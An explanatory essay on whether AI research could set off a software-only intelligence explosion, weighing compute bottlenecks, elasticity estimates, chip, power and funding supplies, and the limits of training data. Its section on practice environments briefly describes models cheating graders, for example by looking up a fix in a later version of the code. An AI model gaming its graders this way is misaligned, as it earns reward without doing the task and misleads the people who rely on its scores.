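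Davidson and colleagues estimated that effective compute had recently been growing about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. In years three and four of the example, it grows more slowly, and an observer could reasonably conclude that the explosion was over. The observer would be right if robots and better planning never shortened construction times and computing power kept doubling once a year, as it might in that case.

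The zeros for software are probably too pessimistic, because more and better chips would make new algorithms possible. The last row may be too optimistic, because by the end of year six the world would have about 8,000 times as much computing power as at the start. Running it would take a lot of new electricity, even if the chips were much more efficient.

### Growth that has been slowing down

Vinding argues against an economic explosion on the grounds that growth in both the economy and computer hardware has slowed. World output grew by more than 5 per cent a year on average in the 1960s and by about 3 per cent in the 2010s, although computers became vastly more powerful in between. The computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson estimated that processors became about 50 per cent faster each year between 1986 and 2003, but were improving by only a few per cent a year by the late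 2010s. If cheap computing were enough to make the economy explode, economic growth should have shown some sign of speeding up over the past fifty years.

Shulman would answer that people were still doing the work. An extra factory is worth much less if nobody is free to run it, so a slowly growing population holds back investment in everything else. Population growth has also slowed, from about 2 per cent a year in the late 1960s to less than 1 per cent now. On this account, past trends don't show what would happen if factories could make their own workers.

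This is a good reason not to extend the old trends into a fully automated economy, but it doesn't explain all of the slowdown. In Hanson's formula for an economy run by people, a fall of 1.2 percentage points in population growth lowers economic growth by only about 0.6 points, but actual growth fell by about 2 points. Slower technological progress and the end of rapid rebuilding and catching up in Europe and Japan probably account for some of the rest. Automation would not necessarily reverse a decline in good ideas.

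The hardware evidence is a more serious problem for Hanson's model, because nearly all the extra growth in it comes from cheaper computers. For now, AI chips are still on the path he assumed. Davidson and Hadshar report that their computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. Davidson and colleagues think present chip technology has room for another hundredfold improvement, or between six and seven doublings. Those would take about 13 years at the current pace but much less time in an explosion. After that, growth would have to come from a new kind of chip or from making more chips.

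Even if machines had little room left to become more efficient, it would still be possible to build more of them. A second power station no better than the first doubles the supply of electricity.

### How it would look from outside

A physical explosion would be hard to hide, since it would require new chip factories, mines, power lines and solar farms, and large orders of equipment for them. Most of these would show up in planning applications, trade figures or satellite pictures. A software-only explosion, by contrast, could take place in a few existing buildings. Its main signs would be AI systems that suddenly did much more with the same computers, and a company could keep those systems to itself for some time.

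This kind of explosion would also involve more countries. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI compute is, and might leave one company far ahead of everyone else. If better chips were also needed, that company would depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the explosion required a huge expansion of industry, China and the Gulf states might do well because they can build quickly. Shulman gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which could allow construction that richer countries refused. Suppliers already have some of this influence because chips and power are scarce.

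Governments would probably have more time to react, because a chip factory takes years to build and officials could see it going up. Yudkowsky describes a gradual scenario, which he attributes to Hanson, in which the upheaval is unprecedented but slow enough to give people some chance to respond.

If a software burst happened first, the extra warning might come too late to help much. In the worked example, the fastest progress comes in year one, before any of the new factories open. Davidson and colleagues also describe a "rapid" scenario, in which software improves a millionfold or more within months and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to build. The physical expansion would then begin at high speed, with no lull beforehand. The amount of warning would depend largely on how far software could advance using the chips that laboratories already had.

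## Does a fixed stock of computers cap software progress?

The main technical objection to a software-only explosion is that new algorithms have to be tested on computers. A laboratory that stops buying chips can still think of new algorithms, but its existing chips limit how many it can test. If millions of AI researchers have to share those chips, most of them may spend their time waiting to run tests.

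### Why research needs compute

Researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a training method will help, so they usually train one small model with the change and another without it, and compare the two. If the change helps, they try it on larger models, where it may stop helping. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted in Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI).

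Some techniques help only large models. Ho thinks training a model to reason step by step would probably not have helped one as small as GPT-2. Somebody could have had the idea in 2019, but they would have needed a much larger model to see its value.

Tests like these use most of a laboratory's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went into the final training of models it released.

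Tom Davidson states the objection fairly in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though he doesn't accept it. AI researchers might design much better experiments than people do, but eventually they would be using every chip as well as they could. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each new one would take more experiments than the last. With no more chips to run them on, progress would slow.

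### A ceiling on the pace

Economists often describe how two inputs work together with this formula:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for research and *L* is research labour, all measured as multiples of today's amounts. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters compared with labour. ρ measures how easily one can replace the other, and corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Compute and labour are substitutes if ρ is above 0 and complements if it is below 0. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, *Y* = *K*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*).

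On a fixed stock of chips, *K* stays at 1. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so the labour term disappears and the pace can never exceed *a*^(1/ρ). With *a* at 0.5, the value Davidson uses, the formula gives these multiples of today's pace:

| ρ | σ | Twice the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
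| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling also depends on *a*, the weight on compute. At a ρ of −0.2, raising *a* from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8.

Economists have estimated ρ for labour and physical capital in other industries. Forethought gives a range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. Writers at Epoch AI made the objection using a σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. They concluded that a software explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold.

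A ceiling of 32 would still allow a very fast burst of software progress, though it wouldn't last. Suppose that β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1, and that software efficiency would take 12 months to double at today's pace. At 32 times that pace, the first doubling would take 11 days, the second 23, and each one after that twice as long as the one before. A laboratory would complete five doublings in just under a year, making its software 32 times as efficient, but the sixth would take another year. A ceiling of 4 would hardly allow an explosion, since the first two doublings would take nine months and the third a full year.

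Even these figures require unlimited labour from the first day. At a ρ of −0.2, a thousand times today's labour would raise the pace only tenfold.

### Lower returns even without a ceiling

If ρ is 0, enough labour can raise the pace to any level, but a fixed stock of chips still weakens the feedback loop. Doubling the number of researchers no longer doubles the research effort, because each of them has half as much compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress would keep accelerating after AI has replaced human researchers and the stock of chips has stopped growing. In terms of the returns to research, *r*, their conditions are:

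| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | *r* is above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − *a*) × *r* is above 1 |
| σ below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

They find the last condition implausible, because it would let a constant number of human researchers set off an explosion without help from AI.

To use the middle condition, we need a value for *a*, the weight of compute. If a company divides its money sensibly between compute and staff, *a* should equal compute's share of its research spending. Ho and Whitfill guessed that this share was between 59 and 75 per cent and settled on two-thirds, which cuts every estimate of *r* to a third. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the highest figure in any of their 90 per cent ranges falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

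They also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth. Each year, the company's compute spending rose about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. That gives an *r* just under 1 before the adjustment and about 0.3 after it. In his later essay for Epoch AI, Ho put software progress at about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. With tenfold progress, OpenAI's *r* would be about 2 before the adjustment and about 0.7 after it.

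On these numbers the feedback loop would fade. Forethought's forecast also allowed for fixed compute, but ended with an *r* of 1.2. Its two deductions for compute took *r* from 4 down to 1.7, nearly as large a cut as Ho and Whitfill's. The results differ mainly because Forethought started from a higher *r*. It had raised *r* to 4 by counting more capable models and improvements made after the main training, which, as Chan and colleagues note, most estimates of *r* neglect. Even a two-thirds cut would have left Forethought with 1.3. Whether *r* ends up above or below 1 therefore depends at least as much on what counts as software progress as on how much compute limits research.

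### What four companies' spending suggests

The arguments so far depend on σ, and until 2025 people had to use estimates from manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. During that decade compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are easy to swap, a company should respond by using much more compute per employee. If they are hard to swap, the ratio should barely move. The formula above implies that

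ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*p*) + a constant,

where *K*/*H* is research compute per employee, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of the line through the data is σ.

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop a software explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version of the model. The largest training runs had grown enormously, and perhaps researchers need experiments of nearly that size. If so, the useful quantity is the number of large experiments a company can run, rather than its raw compute. They measured this as research compute divided by training compute, and allowed for the growth of training runs in the calculation. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the margin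 of error easily includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same facts lead to opposite answers depending on how the price of compute is measured. Suppose a bakery spends a growing share of its budget on ovens. If ovens are getting cheaper, the bakery is probably using them to replace bakers. If ovens are getting more expensive, it probably can't manage without them. AI companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Over those years, a single calculation became much cheaper, while an experiment of the largest size became more expensive, even compared with wages.

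The data can't show which version is right. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu estimated using a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. For the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. Because they calculated research compute from training compute, the second version also uses training compute to explain a quantity derived from it. That leaves little variation for prices to explain and could push the estimate of σ towards zero whatever its true value.

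The ratio is also doubtful. An estimate in Cunningham and colleagues puts final training runs at only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. If that is right, experiments used nine times as much compute as those runs, not a third as much. Much of the compute listed as training in OpenAI's accounts may have gone to experiments.

The first version has problems too. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways and describe the results as similar, which most of them are. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gave 2.30 for the first version and almost exactly zero for the second. But changing how they calculated the price of compute lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1, so compute and labour become complements in both versions. Using only the years from 2020 gave 1.49, with a margin of error that includes values below 1.

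In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues' more limited conclusion seems right: the data count against a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do.

### Doing more with each experiment

Davidson thinks compute will limit AI research less than machinery limits a factory. His arguments, which he presents as a rough research note, vary in strength.

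One objection is that the sceptics extrapolate far beyond their data. Economists usually estimate ρ where the amount of labour per machine varies by about a factor of two, but in a software explosion it would vary by thousands or millions. In the table of ceilings, doubling labour gives a pace of 1.41 if ρ is 0 and 1.33 if ρ is −1, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. Raising labour a thousandfold gives 32 and 2 respectively. This is a good reason to doubt both any exact ceiling taken from manufacturing and any certainty that there is no ceiling.

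Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce can't use the new workers well at first, but over the years its managers can redesign the work around them. Forethought suggests that AI researchers who think very fast could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. In principle, they could even replace compute with labour by working through a model's calculations in their heads instead of running the experiment, but this would save no compute in practice because AI researchers also run on chips.

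Davidson's stronger arguments are that better researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop failures early and learn more from small models. In a survey, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median estimate was six times. Estimates of σ like Whitfill and Wu's leave this out because they treat all researchers as equally able. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, Davidson came to regard a ceiling below 10 as implausible and one below 30 as somewhat implausible. That would put ρ between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling.

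Researchers often predict how a large model would perform by training a series of small models and extrapolating from the results. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it raises the number of experiments only once. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Chan and colleagues think that more research might well improve predictions from small models.

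Better software also lets the same computers run more experiments, because a model of a given ability takes less compute to train. So *K* in the formula, understood as the number of experiments, would grow along with *L*. If both grow in proportion to software efficiency, research effort does too, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling disappears, and the condition for acceleration is again that *r* is above 1. This is the most powerful of Davidson's replies, because an explosion could then happen even if researchers and experiments are strong complements.

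The sceptic answers that researchers need to test ideas on models close to the best ones. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute for research and its largest training run uses 10, so it can run ten full-sized experiments. After software efficiency doubles, the largest run produces a better model but still uses 10 units, so the laboratory can still run only ten experiments of that size. It could run twenty on models as capable as the old ones, but the results might not apply to the new ones.

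Davidson replies that if research depended on experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs, software progress should have slowed down, but he sees no sign that it did. Over ten years, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls this a fair point but thinks it overlooks how much the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small beside the training of GPT-4, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years earlier. Experiments of this size may be what laboratories need. This weakens Davidson's evidence. Laboratories had more and more compute throughout the period, so their progress with fewer full-sized experiments doesn't show that they could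 progress without growth in compute. It also gives some support to his conclusion, since a laboratory that stopped buying chips could still run as many of these mid-sized experiments as before.

Davidson's last argument is that there are many ways to improve AI, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Laboratories might make a lot of progress with better data, or with better tools built around an existing model. The argument works if these methods are alternatives, but fails if they are parts of one process. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that splits its compute equally between two parts. If AI cuts the compute one part needs by a factor of a thousand, the total falls by almost half, and further cuts to that part barely reduce it. They expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic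 design of models, where checking takes a lot. That would produce a spurt of progress that ends when the easily checked parts need almost no compute.

Davidson put the chance of a large software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, where "large" means a gain of at least 100,000 times in less than a year without more hardware. He thinks compute is unlikely to prevent the early stages but could well limit the later ones.

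### Improvements that pay off only at scale

The argument about small experiments depends on what kinds of improvement are left to find. Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab divided past improvements to language models into those that help at any size and those that help only with a lot of compute, which do little for small models or even make them worse.

Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, is an example of the second kind. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important as models grew.

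The team then tested several improvements on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any size together reduced the compute needed for a given result about 3.5-fold. Josephson estimates from the published record that the transformer's gain is 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale. He guesses that scale-dependent improvements account for about 99 per cent of all gains so far.

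That percentage is very uncertain. The team tested only one model size, and sorted the improvements partly by whether they appeared in large or small models. It also left out post-training, the later stages in which models learn to follow instructions and reason. Much recent progress has come from those stages.

Josephson cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress with limited hardware. American export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to the best chips, but it trained the model in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used about 31 million, on more powerful chips, for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale. This would be less of a problem for a company at the start of a software explosion than for a small laboratory, because the company would already own some of the largest computers in the world. It could use every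 method that works at its current scale, but not methods that need larger machines, and it would not get the greater benefits that existing methods provide at larger scale.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest how large those growing benefits can be. Ho reports in his essay for Epoch AI that in training runs of 10^15 operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the design it replaced, and at 3 × 10^16 operations it was 26 times as efficient. A thirtyfold increase in compute would therefore have raised measured software efficiency fourfold without any new invention. If the trend continues to 10^23 operations, the total gain since the older design exceeds 20,000-fold. That gain comes mainly from the transformer and a later discovery about how to balance the size of a model against the amount of data.

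Gains of this kind would stop on a fixed stock of chips. But the largest experiments used 10^18 operations, so the figure of 20,000 relies on extrapolating the trend to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho thinks the finding matters but warns against relying too heavily on one paper.

He also suggests that better data may explain the rapid gains. If software had improved tenfold a year over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Over the same period, developers went from using raw web pages to choosing, cleaning and writing text for the abilities they wanted. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over a billion dollars.

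A laboratory might be able to improve its data without larger training runs, so this explanation is more favourable to a software-only explosion. Ho suggests that AI researchers might cause one just by building better practice tasks for models.

Some of the gains from data, however, depend on compute that is left out of the count. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability and took only 3 per cent of the compute. That thirtyfold reduction excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation alone also can't take a laboratory beyond its best model. It would still help in an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory could run more copies of its best AI researcher if each needed less compute, but the gains would run out unless the laboratory could also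 train better teachers.

Ho concludes that compute bottlenecks are probably strong and that a software explosion is less likely than he used to think. He still sees about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in one year, which is within Davidson's range of 10 to 40 per cent, although the two describe the evidence very differently. Both forecasts are for an extreme gain, equal to five years of software progress at Ho's estimate of tenfold a year. A laboratory could fall well short of that and still make two or three years' progress in one.

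### Experiments that could settle it

Since past data can't separate the effects of labour and compute, several researchers have proposed trials. Ho and Whitfill suggested giving researchers different compute budgets at random and comparing how much each discovers. They also suggested testing how often an algorithm that works in small training runs still works in large ones. Whitfill and Wu said they planned to run their own randomised trials.

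As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial that gives teams random amounts of both labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues asked AI companies in September to run one, though they acknowledge that it would be expensive. A version that used AI workers instead of people would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) notes that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves a full treatment to later work.

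The survey would be easy to run, but it probably wouldn't settle much. According to the table of ceilings, doubling the researchers raises the pace by 33 per cent if the ceiling is 2 and by 41 per cent if there is no ceiling, and managers can't guess precisely enough to tell those apart.

A trial with AI workers could be much more informative, because a company can increase their number a thousandfold, which it can't do with people. Suppose it gave several teams the same number of chips for experiments but gave some teams a thousand times as many AI workers. If those teams made progress 30 times as fast as the others, compute would hardly be a bottleneck at this scale. If they were only twice as fast, the sceptics would be right, at least for AI workers of present ability. The company would also have to check whether the discoveries still worked in its largest models, which would take full-size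 training runs that only a few companies can afford.

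## What AI software draws from outside the laboratory

An AI laboratory depends on outside sources for chips, electricity, money, staff, tools, training data and a way to judge how good its models are. According to the economy-wide view, these needs keep AI software advancing at close to the pace of its suppliers. One way to check this is to imagine each supply stopping for a year while the others continue.

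Some of what a laboratory uses is a stock, which it already has and can keep using, such as a chip or a copy of a program. Other inputs, such as electricity, are flows, which have to keep arriving. The distinction matters because only a flow that has to grow as the software improves can tie the laboratory to the pace of the economy.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data quickly. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the HBM. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and joins it to the memory (packaging) about 8 weeks before. Those times assume the factories already exist. One new $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not open until 2030, according to a Czech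 news report, Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

Memory and packaging have limited the production of AI chips more than processors have. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processors. They could have got more processors by outbidding phone makers, but little HBM or packaging was left to buy. Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025.

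Samsung has allocated all the HBM4, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, that it will make in 2027. It expects the shortage to worsen that year and continue in 2028, according to *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), a report by the Russian trade outlet CNews. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Both companies benefit when customers believe these forecasts and sign long contracts. Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that some investors feared oversupply instead.

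For now, AI is growing partly at the expense of other industries. Samsung is switching factories from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips, which has helped raise the price of memory for phones and laptops. The company expects phone shipments to fall by more than 10 per cent in 2026. This partly supports the economy-wide view, because AI can divert existing memory production from other industries only once. But it also shows that a small part of the economy can grow quickly for years by outbidding the rest.

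Supply has kept growing despite the shortages. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The installed stock tripled during 2025, and it would keep rising even if sales leveled off, because most of the older chips would still be running.

If chip deliveries stopped for a year, a laboratory would keep nearly all of its computing power. Even if one chip in twenty failed, a threefold gain in software efficiency would far outweigh the loss. The laboratory would lose the growth in compute, to which Forethought attributes half of recent progress, and any software gains that need larger machines. How much of the remaining progress would continue depends on how strongly the compute available for experiments limits research.

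The richest laboratories might keep adding computing power even during a shortage, because they could rent more of what already exists. Epoch AI found that leading laboratories still used less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total in 2025.

### Electricity and money

Electricity is the clearest example of a flow. Utilities and on-site generators supply it, and training stops as soon as the supply stops. But a fixed stock of chips needs no more power as its software improves, so a freeze on new power supplies would only prevent the laboratory from connecting more chips.

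Developers have been adding power quickly. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks them through satellite pictures and permits. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, and Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates equal about 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so computing capacity per unit of power has been rising by roughly 40 per cent a year.

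Local opposition may slow the construction of data centres. Protests led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A laboratory that already has a full data centre could continue its research, but would find it harder to expand.

Laboratories get money from customers and investors and spend most of it on compute. They often rent their chips. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Unlike a laboratory that owns its chips, one that rents them must keep paying to use them. If its income stopped for a year, it would lose access to them long before they wore out.

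Research on fixed hardware could continue on constant spending, but the recent expansion has required spending to rise sharply each year. Computing infrastructure accounted for 1.4 per cent of American GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7 per cent before the boom. Three more doublings would take it above 11 per cent. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow within months. Its August case study of Anthropic nevertheless concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

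Money may be the least predictable limit on the physical inputs. Laboratories depend mainly on investors rather than revenue, and investors can change their minds in less time than it takes to build a factory.

### Staff, tools and ideas

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. The largest laboratories have doubled or tripled their staff each year, mostly by hiring people already trained at universities and other companies. If hiring stopped, the existing staff would keep working. A software-only explosion would in any case begin when AI systems could replace them.

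Laboratories also use a lot of outside software, including operating systems, programming languages and tools for training models. Almost all of this is a stock, since a copy keeps working even if its author never updates it. It may develop security problems, but AI systems that can do research should be able to fix many of those themselves.

Ideas from outside are harder to do without. In Burtsev's model, laboratories that learn from one another can sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. Cutting a laboratory off from the others could therefore end an explosion, even if the laboratory continued its research and had plenty of chips and power.

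### What it costs to practise

Much of a model's ability now comes from practice. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever worked. The task takes place in an environment, which might be a folder of code or an imitation of an office program. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers, describe, for example, an imitation of Excel. The model has to produce a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares it with a correct one.

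Specialised start-ups build many of these environments, and older data companies and the laboratories' own staff build others. A typical task costs between $200 and $2,000. An imitation website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost $300,000. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for half a million tasks at $2,000 each.

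This is much less than laboratories spend on compute. Projections put OpenAI's research and development compute at around $19 billion in 2026. But Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that the two are complements. They consider a task on which each attempt produces 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million, and the model makes 64 attempts:

0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480.

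If the laboratory uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if a bad task wastes all that compute. The three men run Mechanize, a company that sells environments, so they benefit from higher prices, but their calculation is reasonable.

A laboratory can buy a training environment once and reuse it, but as a model improves, it needs harder tasks. Training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so a model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached around 70 per cent.

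The supply of new practice tasks therefore has to keep pace with the software, and the economy-wide view depends on this. If the supply stopped for a year, a laboratory could still use its old tasks to test more efficient training methods, but its best model would gradually run out of things to learn from them.

The people who make tasks don't expect money or a lack of experts to be the main obstacle. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. The checks matter because models find ways to cheat. For example, a model asked to repair a program may look up the fix in a later version of the code, and training would then reward the cheating.

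The share of AI progress that comes from better data is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any figures even for what laboratories spend on data.

### Abilities whose tests lie in the world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes the case for outside data much further. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research, but he denies that the automated researchers could then, without leaving the data centre, quickly produce a system that excels at everything. He argues that they would instead produce a system that excels at the laboratory's tests.

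Reed's argument starts from the uneven abilities of current models, which can outscore law graduates on the bar exam but can't come close to practising law. He thinks this is because models become good at what they can practise. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, which is the actual work of programming, but for most other jobs it contains advice and commentary about the work. Training a model on such material is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. There is no public archive of successful negotiations, for example, to match GitHub, where programmers store their code.

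A better algorithm might learn from much less data, but Reed argues that this doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

A laboratory could try to simulate the missing practice, but it would need to know what counts as success. Reed points out that this is a problem even in programming. On SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A laboratory that trained its models to score well on such a test might raise the scores without producing more usable code. It would have even more trouble grading a simulated election campaign or restaurant.

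Reed's last argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Markets reveal what people want through the choices they make, so some of this information doesn't exist until someone offers them a choice, and no simulator could supply it, however intelligent. Reed compares this to playing *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within five minutes.

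Reed concludes that AI will gain most abilities only as fast as companies use it and share the results. That could be slow, because the organisations that have the data may refuse to share it. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its website and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Reed adds that a laboratory could set up its own businesses to get the data, but this would also take time and a lot of money.

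The argument is strongest for work that depends on how other people respond, such as politics, sales and management. It is weaker for work where the records exist but are private. Hospitals have detailed records of treatments and their results, and a laboratory that bought access could use them for years. Reed himself expects the owners of such data to gain power, which implies that much of the data laboratories lack has already been collected.

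He also says he has seen no compelling evidence that practice on one kind of task leads to broad improvement. There is at least some evidence that it does. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, OpenAI's model o3 learned to work out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to. But that task has a definite answer, and the example doesn't show that a model could learn to run a company in the same way.

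A more serious objection is that people manage new jobs without prior practice because they learn as they go. An AI that learned on the job much faster than people might need only days of real-world experience, so its late start would hardly matter. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could develop such a system, since they would have no real problems on which to compare learning methods.

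A laboratory could train a model on half of its games and programming languages, then measure how quickly the model learned the other half. The laboratory could use this test to improve models' ability to learn, without any new data. It is much less clear whether a model that learns games quickly would also learn negotiation quickly, since a single negotiation can take months and there may be no second attempt.

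### What a laboratory can check by itself

Reed grants that coding is an exception, and for a software-only explosion it is a very large one. The feedback loop needs AI that is good at AI research, and a laboratory can check much of that research on its own computers. It can measure whether a program runs faster, or whether a new training method reaches the same score with less compute. Its own engineers also use its coding models every day and reject bad changes, which corrects some of the faults that automatic graders miss.

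Cunningham and colleagues describe what might follow by separating narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Let *E* be the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in software efficiency raises the amount of further improvement per year. Software progress accelerates if *E* is above 1. Let *s* be the percentage change in how strongly broad abilities respond to efficiency when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Broad abilities accelerate only if

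*E* + *s* > 1.

If *E* is 1.1 and *s* is −0.2, the sum is 0.9. Each doubling of software efficiency makes software progress about 7 per cent faster, but the same proportional gain in efficiency then improves broad abilities by about 13 per cent less. Progress in broad abilities therefore slows by about 7 per cent with each doubling. There would be a software explosion in the laboratory, but it would have much less effect on most of the economy.

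The two kinds of ability may not be so distinct. Choosing which problem to work on takes judgement, and no quick test shows whether the choice was right. Cunningham and colleagues think AI researchers might do well on benchmarks but fail to invent methods that let models learn in unfamiliar settings. They add, however, that a narrow system might discover such a method while trying to raise a benchmark score, and broad abilities could then catch up quickly.

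A laboratory can also make much of its own practice material. It can have a model insert a fault into a working program, then use the program's existing tests to grade the repairs, and it can repeat this as often as it likes without outside help. The record of how a model solved a difficult task can help train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI systems could also help design future environments.

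Quality is the main difficulty for now. Erdil and colleagues warn that tasks a program produces in bulk tend to be less varied and less useful for training. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many imitation websites are useless because people have AI write them carelessly and leave them full of bugs. Another worried about how to stop contractors from having language models write their tasks. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, so this problem will probably shrink.

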